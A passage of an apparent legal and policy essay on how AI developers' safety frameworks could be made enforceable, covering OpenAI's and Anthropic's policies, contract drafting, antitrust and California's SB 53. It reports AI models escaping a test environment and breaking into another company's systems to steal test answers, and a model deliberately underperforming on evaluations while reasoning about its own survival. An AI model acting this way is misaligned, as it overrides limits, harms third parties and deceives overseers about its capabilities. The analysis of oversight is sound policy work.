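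Whichever reading is right, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of this ability and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the results, but the US government's AI testing centre had seen the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which did not check the model's actions in real time, would not have been adequate for a formal report on misalignment safeguards.

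OpenAI therefore assumed that the model had High cyber capability when it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy when it couldn't measure autonomy reliably. Although each assumption might be defensible, the framework specified neither, so the company could choose how to treat uncertain results after seeing them.

| Part of the clause | OpenAI's framework | What remains open |
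|---|---|---|
| Capability | High cyber capability | Whether the model must also have long-range autonomy |
| Test | Benchmarks and a "holistic judgment" | How to measure autonomy |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Whether an independent expert has any role beyond advice |
| Action | Misalignment safeguards "meeting High standard" | Which safeguards, since the framework gives only examples |
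| Deadline | Large-scale internal deployment | How much use is "large-scale" |
| Inconclusive test | An internal safety group may ask for more research | What to assume in the meantime |

### What happened later

In July 2026, two OpenAI models more advanced than GPT-5.3-Codex escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They had reportedly worked on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy in February. But OpenAI later disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring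 had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

The break-in also started an argument about the framework's highest level, Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Midas Project's founder thought the models had probably crossed the threshold, but accepted that "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

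For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has specified the safeguards, before any of them work, although the framework elsewhere requires sufficient safeguards during development.

OpenAI first applied the Critical label to a later model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety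 overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September.

The company did slow down, at what it described as great cost. But some smaller-scale training continued in August, and an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether that was allowed. The framework doesn't define "halt" or specify whether the duty begins when OpenAI can't rule out the capability or only when OpenAI confirms it.

The misalignment clause may have since lost its legal importance. In its undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California act. It defines High cyber capability in much the same way but doesn't tie misalignment safeguards to it.

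### A clause with one reading

OpenAI could have settled the question about autonomy by adding a few words to the requirement. It could have added "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" if it meant what the Midas Project understood, or "only if the model also has long-range autonomy" if it meant what it wrote in the system card. But the second wording would still need a rule for a model whose autonomy nobody can measure.

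The version below makes an exception for models that can't act alone, but the developer must prove that the exception applies. It is written for X's contract with Y, and E is an independent expert they both chose. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. A model has "High cyber capability" if it can complete an attack on any system in Schedule A without human help.
> 2. X will run the tests in Schedule B on every new model before Internal Use, and send E the results. "Internal Use" means use by more than 50 people at X, or any use in which the model can alter X's training code or security systems.
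> 3. E will decide within 14 days whether the model has High cyber capability. If E cannot rule it out, X will treat the model as having it.
> 4. X will not begin Internal Use of a model with High cyber capability until E certifies that every safeguard in Schedule C is working.
> 5. Clause 4 does not apply if E certifies that the model cannot work for more than eight hours without human direction. X must prove this with direct tests. If the tests are inconclusive, clause 4 applies.
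> 6. Until E decides, X will treat the model as having High cyber capability.

Under these terms, OpenAI would have had to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as it did. But it had no direct test of autonomy, so it could not have used the exception in clause 5. Its staff could not have used the model widely until an expert approved the safeguards. That might have delayed useful work, including safety work, for weeks, and some developers would refuse to sign.

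OpenAI has since adopted a rule with a similar default for its own monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### When a promise is too vague to enforce

Precision also affects whether a court will enforce a promise. Under section 33 of the Restatement, an agreement isn't a contract unless its terms are reasonably certain, meaning that they give a court a basis for deciding whether someone has broken the promise and for choosing an appropriate remedy. Missing terms may also suggest that the parties never meant to make a deal.

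Courts differ in how much vagueness they tolerate. In Varney v. Ditmars, a 1916 New York case, an architect had promised a draftsman a "fair share" of his profits on top of his salary. The court refused to enforce the promise because nothing in it showed how to calculate the share. In Corthell v. Summit Thread Co., a 1933 Maine case, a company had promised an employee "reasonable recognition" for his inventions and kept the right to decide the amount. The company had accepted the inventions, and the court held that it had to pay a reasonable sum.

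X's promise of "adequate safeguards" is closer to the architect's promise. A judge can estimate what an invention is worth from what people pay for similar ones, but has no comparable standard for safeguards on a new kind of AI model. Y would have even more trouble getting an order to stop deployment. X could be held in contempt of court for disobeying the order, so it would have to make clear what X must do.

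Ambiguity is a less serious defect than vagueness. OpenAI's misalignment clause had two fairly definite meanings, and if it had been part of a contract, a court could have chosen between them. The court would have asked how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and might have resolved any remaining doubt against OpenAI because it wrote them. It would have given little weight to an intention that OpenAI revealed only on the day of the release. The other party would still have had a claim, though the ambiguity would have made it slower and less predictable.

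A promise can also fail because the developer keeps too much control over it. If X promises to add safeguards only when it thinks they are necessary, it has arguably promised nothing. OpenAI's framework leaves the company some of this control. The chief executive can accept any remaining risk, and the company may lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands and which it merely encourages or allows. American courts can often uphold such a promise by requiring the company to use its discretion in good faith. But a chief executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe meets that requirement even if most experts disagree.

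### Anthropic's number and its "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a numerical threshold with a very open-ended standard. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

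"Double" could mean several things. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the compute it uses, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. Together they produce a ninefold "effective scaleup". Someone might think that doubling this means 18-fold. Anthropic instead defines it as two years of normal progress in one year:

9 × 9 = 81

If normal progress multiplies effective compute by *g* each year, the threshold is *g*², so the result is very sensitive to the choice of *g*. If Anthropic decided that normal progress was 12-fold, the threshold would rise from 81 to 144, and a year of 100-fold progress would no longer cross it.

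Anthropic chooses the baseline itself, considering both the rate of progress it would expect and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must then judge whether automation caused the change. The figure of 81 removes one ambiguity, but two people could still disagree about whether progress had doubled in a given year.

A model can reach OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement by producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. The fixed 2024 baseline leaves less to argue about, but nobody could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold this way until it had kept up the pace for months. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to measure.

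Anthropic is much less exact about what should happen once a developer passes the threshold. It recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that, among other things, its models would not make even users backed by a powerful state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would ultimately like third parties to judge their arguments.

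As a contract term, "strong argument" would give Y little on its own, because X could always produce an argument and find a consultant to call it strong. The 81-fold figure would be easier to apply, but only as a trigger, because it doesn't specify what X has to do once progress reaches that rate. Anthropic does attach one fairly definite duty to its threshold. It must have an outside expert review a risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to assess the risk.

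### Fixed tests and expert judgment

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A driver who does 59 in thick fog obeys the rule but probably breaches the standard. Rules are easier to apply, but they can fail in conditions the drafter didn't foresee. AI developers have had this problem with fixed tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It later stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid". It revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes also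 gave the company more freedom, which is a reason to be sceptical of them, but the technical difficulties are real.

Whether a model crosses a contract's safety threshold can depend on which test the contract uses. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated computer networks, where completing a scenario meant succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Irregular, an outside security lab, tried the model on a different set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. The model might have crossed a threshold based on OpenAI's scenarios but would not have crossed one based on Irregular's.

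Tests also go out of date. By September 2026, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another version from 20 flaws made public more recently.

A fixed test is also easier to game. A developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, or make little effort to bring out its full ability. The model might also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions testing ability in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

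These are good reasons not to rely on a test score alone, but they don't justify a promise nobody can enforce. X and Y can use a standard and name the person who will apply it. They can replace the vague phrase "adequate safeguards" with "safeguards that E has certified as adequate," because a court can easily find out whether E signed the certificate. Construction contracts have long worked this way, with an architect or engineer certifying that the builder has finished the job.

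Courts usually respect such decisions. In Kihlberg v. United States (1878), a contractor carried army supplies for a price that depended on distance, and the contract let the army's chief quartermaster in the district determine the distance. The contractor complained that the quartermaster's figures were shorter than the usual route. The Supreme Court held that the figures were final unless the quartermaster had acted fraudulently or made a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith.

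The quartermaster worked for one of the parties, and so do the people who interpret the developers' frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. Insiders know the models best and can act quickly, which suits a company managing its own risks. Y should not accept the same arrangement in a contract, because *Kihlberg* suggests she would have little chance of overturning an honest decision in X's favour.

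An outside expert would be better for Y, though the expert would need direct access to the model and a fee that doesn't depend on the answer. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The expert could also be wrong, and a court would rarely correct the mistake.

X and Y could reduce that risk by combining a fixed test with E's judgment. If a model passed every test in Schedule B, it would count as having High cyber capability, and E couldn't decide otherwise. If it failed some, E could still find that it had the capability, for example because it seemed to be underperforming on purpose. E could also replace a test that no longer measured the capability well, after giving both sides written reasons. The definition in clause 1 would stay the same, unless the contract also let X rewrite it whenever a model came close to meeting it.

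## Limit amendment and withdrawal

If Developer X can rewrite its compute cap whenever it likes, it can always avoid breaking the cap. The day before a large training run, X can raise the cap from 10^27 to 10^28 and publish the new version. It can change a safety threshold just as easily. The contract therefore has to specify who can change the promise, how quickly, and with whose agreement.

### When one side can rewrite the promise

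American courts call a promise illusory if its own wording lets the promisor do as it pleases. In Strong v. Sheffield, an 1895 New York case, a woman guaranteed her husband's debt to her uncle. In return, the uncle promised not to collect it "until such time as I want my money". He waited about two years, but the court refused to enforce the guarantee because he could have demanded payment at any time and so had promised her nothing.

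Published company terms can fail in the same way. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas held that the video-rental company Blockbuster could not make its online customers arbitrate their disputes, because it could change its terms at any time, with or without notice, and apply the changes to disputes that had already arisen. Seven years earlier, the Texas Supreme Court had upheld an arbitration programme at the engineering company Halliburton. Halliburton could also change its rules, but its promise to arbitrate was binding because it had to give ten days' notice and could not apply a change to disputes it already knew about.

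A legally binding promise can still be easy to withdraw. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, told its managers that it would offer them job security so long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and former managers sued. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that the company could end the policy even if no such change had occurred. It only had to keep the policy for a reasonable time, give reasonable notice and preserve any benefits employees had already earned. If a researcher at X persuaded a court that the safety framework was part of her employment contract, X could probably withdraw it on similar terms.

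Under an ordinary contract, a company would need the other party's agreement to change its compute cap. A public pledge has no other party, so although the company can consult outsiders, none of them can block a change.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer uses that freedom over time. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safeguards for their level. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

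The table draws on the change log that Anthropic attaches to the policy.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but drops fixed tests and doubles the maximum interval between full assessments to six months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds, but drops the promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below |
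| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with plans, reports and commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research and confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
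| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again and requires public disclosure of redactions |

When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the newest.

Some of these changes strengthened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, and version 3.2 gave it more power to check the company's account of its own risks. Other changes came after Anthropic had trouble keeping to the old text. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. The argument is reasonable and three days hardly matter, but if the policy had been a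 contract, the other party could have refused the extension or asked for something in return.

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That may well be right, but when a change comes this late, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company weakened the requirement in order to meet it.

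Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic split its old promise into measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must obtain outside review of some reports. The firmest new duties therefore concern what Anthropic must publish and whom it must consult. The old version had also promised that Anthropic would not go ahead without adequate safeguards.

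### The argument for dropping the promise

In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the thresholds did little to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would likely need help from national security agencies.

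These rest on an argument about collective action. The danger to the public depends on every developer, not only the most careful one. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

The argument has some force, but Anthropic admitted in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". Its policy had also allowed for the situation since version 2.0, in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk publicly and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic could have relied on that exception if the situation arose and kept the promise to pause in all other cases.

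Critics have also questioned the assumption that rivals would continue if Anthropic paused. Some rivals may be hurrying because Anthropic is, in which case a pause would ease some of the pressure on them. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine in February that he understood the reasons for the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

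Anthropic's experience supports the critics on one point. It credits the old policy with forcing it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, which it needed to meet its ASL-3 standard. It hopes that public goals will have a similar effect. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But that goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a product, so meeting it reveals little about how the company would treat a goal that did.

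Better evidence came in November. In its share-offering filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

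So Anthropic paused without the old promise in place. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he described the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end the pause as freely as it began it. A pause in general release also lets the company keep training models and using them internally, both of which the 2023 promise to "pause the scaling" was partly meant to restrain.

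### Exit controls and what they cost

A promise that nobody can change is dangerous in another way. Suppose that in early 2028 X's researchers discover that the safest design they know needs 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 20% more than the cap allows. Keeping the promise would make X's models less safe. How much harm that does depends on the contract's terms for amendment and withdrawal.

A notice period is the simplest control. X could withdraw, but only 90 days after telling Y. If the new design really is safer, the rule delays X by 90 days. The period should be longer than a full-size training run, which takes X's cluster about 58 days. With 30 days' notice, X could give notice on the day it started a run and be free of the cap before reaching it. Anthropic's policy requires no notice, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

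Publishing reasons for a change burdens a company even less. Anthropic records the differences between versions, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. For its roadmap, Anthropic also tries not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This test is sensible, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has been met. Having to publish reasons embarrasses a company that has none and may reveal trade secrets, but it doesn't prevent the change.

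Requiring consent does limit amendment, but it matters whose consent the contract requires. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust can veto an outside reviewer but not a new version of the policy. A board can restrain a hasty chief executive, but it owes its duties to the company that wants to be released from the commitment.

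Requiring Y's consent is a stronger limit, but an expensive one if the cap is a mistake. If the larger model would earn X an extra $300 million, Y could refuse to sign until X offered her a large part of it. Y might also agree too readily because she owns shares in X, leaving only Charity Z to object. Under the Restatement, X and Y could normally cancel Z's rights without Z's consent until Z had relied on the promise, sued on it or accepted it at their request. The contract should prevent this by requiring Z's signed consent to any change too.

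A fixed term limits how long a mistake can last. The cap expires on 1 January 2029, so X would lose less than a year. A fixed term may also bind X more firmly than a promise to hold back "indefinitely", because courts often let a party end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice, much as the court did in *Asmus*. However, X would have an incentive to prepare a very large run for 2 January. Y could reduce that risk by requiring the parties to start renewal talks six months before the cap expires.

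A clause barring unwritten changes protects both sides from disputed claims that a term was changed orally. In Rock Advertising v MWB (2018), a tenant in serviced offices had fallen behind on its payments and claimed that the landlord's credit controller had agreed by phone to a new schedule. Their contract allowed only signed, written changes, and the UK Supreme Court held that the oral one had no effect. American judges have been less consistent. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in 1919 that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other". New York has since passed a statute that makes such clauses generally enforceable, with exceptions for conduct and reliance. The clause could delay X in an emergency, when it might need more computing power within hours to fix a dangerous model and could not rely on Y's oral consent alone.

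The last control ends the promise when legislation replaces it, which is how the 2023 White House commitments were supposed to end. This saves X from following two sets of rules, but a weak law could replace a strong promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, raised a related objection to a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no bill. X's cap should therefore lapse only if a statute sets a limit at least as strict.

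Combining these controls, the contract could provide:

> 1. X, Y and Z may change this agreement only in a document that all three have signed.
> 2. X may ask E to permit a named training run above the cap. X must publish its reasons at least 90 days before the run starts, leaving out only what E agrees is confidential.
> 3. E may permit the run only if E certifies that the run will reduce the risk from X's models. E may set a higher limit for that run but may not change the cap for any other run.
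> 4. The cap ends early only if a law in force sets the same limit or a lower one for X.

If the independent expert, E, controls exceptions, Y cannot charge for her consent. E could still refuse a good request, and in that case X would have lost 90 days and perhaps the safer model. Some developers would want a right to go to a second expert.

### Promises that depend on rivals

X may also want to escape if a competitor races ahead. An appendix to Anthropic's policy deals with this by making three commitments that depend on what others do:

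- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
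- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold. These commitments do not cover the most worrying case, in which Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one.

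The commitment to match careful competitors is also easy to escape, because it requires evidence about all of them. Suppose there are five, and for each one there is an 80% chance that Anthropic can get strong evidence of good safeguards. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting it for all five is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

One secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the commitment, however careful the other four were.

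Evidence of this kind is scarce even with a company's cooperation. METR had access to private data when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the automated-research threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97, just under a doubling, from figures in the private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A rival would have much less evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

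A drafter can choose whether X stays bound when it is unclear what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's commitments bind it only when it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it is not bound when the evidence is uncertain. X's contract could instead keep X bound unless an auditor certified that a named rival had exceeded the same compute cap. Training compute suits this purpose better than the quality of a safety argument, because the auditor would only have to answer yes or no and could keep the rival's figures secret. But a certificate would be hard to obtain if the rival refused the auditor access, so X would want a fallback, such as release if the rival refused access for 60 days.

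### Who moves first

A simple game shows what a conditional promise can achieve. Developers X and W each decide whether to keep to a compute cap. The illustrative figures are their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars.

| | W keeps to the cap | W exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps to the cap | X 3, W 3 | X 0, W 4 |
| X exceeds the cap | X 4, W 0 | X 1, W 1 |

X earns more by exceeding the cap whatever W does: 4 instead of 3 if W stays within it, and 1 instead of 0 if W exceeds it. W faces the same choice, so both exceed the cap and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by staying within it. If X promised unconditionally to stay within the cap and kept that promise, W would still exceed it, and W would earn 4 and X 0 (top right of the table).

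Now suppose each promises to keep to the cap as long as the other does, and whoever breaks it first pays a penalty of 2. X would earn 4 − 2 = 2 by breaking the cap while W kept to it, which is less than 3. If the auditor catches a breach with probability *q*, X has no reason to cheat as long as

4 − 2*q* ≤ 3, or *q* ≥ 1/2

Each company now does better by keeping to the cap, provided it expects the other to do the same. The penalty has removed the temptation to cheat, but if X expects W to exceed the cap, X will still exceed it too for fear of being left behind. The figures also omit any harm to the public, which might be a reason to want the cap even where both companies would rather race.

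That fear can stop conditional promises from ever taking effect. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule about matching careful competitors, each could wait for the others to become careful first. X and W could avoid this by signing at the same time, or by leaving signed copies with an escrow agent who releases them only when both have arrived. With more companies, one holdout can block the arrangement. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states. To prevent that, a cap might take effect once the four largest developers had signed, and allow them to leave if a fifth passed the limit.

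A developer can also go first with a small commitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that AI companies and the White House later advocated similar steps for the whole industry in an accord. Going first may have helped, though the sequence doesn't prove it. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a large training run.

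In a 2022 paper, "Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development", The Anh Han and three co-authors built a mathematical model of developers racing for a prize. Developers can work safely, which is slower and costs more, or cut corners and risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. They tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. The researchers compared a rule that punished all risk-taking with one that let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punished only signatories who broke it.

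Punishing everyone could backfire when the risk was low, by discouraging fast work that would have been better for society by the model's measure. The voluntary agreements produced good outcomes in every scenario of a short race that the researchers examined. That is encouraging for a signed commitment, but the result assumes much of what X and Y would have to build. Agreements in the model are binding, and someone can identify and punish those who break them. The model also assumes that a disaster harms the developer that took the risk. If it harmed mainly the public, developers would have less reason to sign, and fast work would be less beneficial to society. Finally, the model has developers copy successful strategies within a large population, which doesn't describe a handful of companies that watch one another closely.

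### When rivals agree to train less

An agreement between X and W might be illegal even if it made everyone safer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. Companies can face fines and claims for three times the loss they caused, and executives can go to prison. X and W would argue that compute is an input rather than a product, so a court should weigh the benefits of their cap. But a limit on training would probably leave customers with fewer or less capable models.

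Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. X and W would be making a similar claim about racing to build larger models.

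European law has more room for such agreements. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least efficient washing machines, because this would benefit the environment and consumers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A cap that kept dangerous models off the market would be more like the washing machine agreement, but it would start to resemble the diesel agreement if it also slowed work on better safeguards.

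A promise to an investor carries less risk, because X can decide alone to make its cap depend on what W does. The risk returns if Y owns shares in both companies and collects matching promises from each, because a court might infer that X and W had agreed with each other through her.

AI companies have so far limited their joint promises to subjects that carry less antitrust risk. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Common audit practices are much easier to defend under antitrust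 law than a common limit on training, though regular meetings give rivals a chance to discuss more than standards.

The accord was published with a page of signatures, so in form it is closer to a contract than the White House and Seoul pledges were. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". His support would not protect the companies from antitrust liability if they later agreed to a compute cap. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials knew about it and went along with it.

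Companies that want a shared limit have lawful options. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, although private parties could still sue after a favourable answer. The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Using it for a limit on training would be new. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, and the Supreme Court has protected such lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

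The developers have disagreed about how much to do before such a law exists. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development and planned to help build the systems for it. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. By November, Amodei was also proposing legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A statutory limit would bind X and W on the same day without either needing the other's signature.

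## Give a public authority power to enforce

A state can enforce Developer X's promises without giving consideration or being a party to the contract. A legislature can require X to keep its published promises and authorize an official to sue if it doesn't. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that do some of this, and older laws on deception and share sales cover some of the same conduct. OpenAI has signed an agreement with California's attorney general, which is probably the closest example of a written AI safety commitment to a public authority.

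### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires developers above its compute threshold, if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. This almost reverses the 1677 statute of frauds, because a large developer that writes nothing down breaks the law instead of gaining a defence.

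The words "comply with" give the framework its legal force. Suppose X included the sample pledge in its framework, as a way of limiting catastrophic risk, and then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. He would not have to show that anyone had paid for the promise, relied on it or lost money, and it would not matter whether anyone at X had signed it.

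Only the attorney general can recover the penalty, but a private claimant might be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money through an unlawful business practice seek a refund or a court order. The state's supreme court has allowed such claims even where the law the business broke gives private people no right to sue. SB 53 doesn't clearly rule them out, but few people would lose money because X exceeded a compute cap.

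X also decides what to promise. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, but requires the developer only to describe its approach to each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), calls this "a very light-touch approach". This approach gives developers a reason to be vague, because the state can penalise them for breaking any definite promise they add.

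OpenAI may have responded to that incentive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of groups that criticised the company's restructuring, compared the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, with the older Preparedness Framework. The newer document omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability. On outside testing, it states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI is right that only the newer document counts under SB 53, the act doesn't cover the company's firmest promises. California could reply that the act's definition of a framework is broad enough to include both documents.

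The rule on changes is also weak. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It needs no approval and doesn't have to give advance notice, so X could raise its cap the day before a larger run and publish its justification four weeks later. In the meantime, it could not claim to be following the old cap, because the act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

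Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to the committee's analysis, they did the following to meet opponents' concerns:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- added the exception for good-faith statements
- made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential

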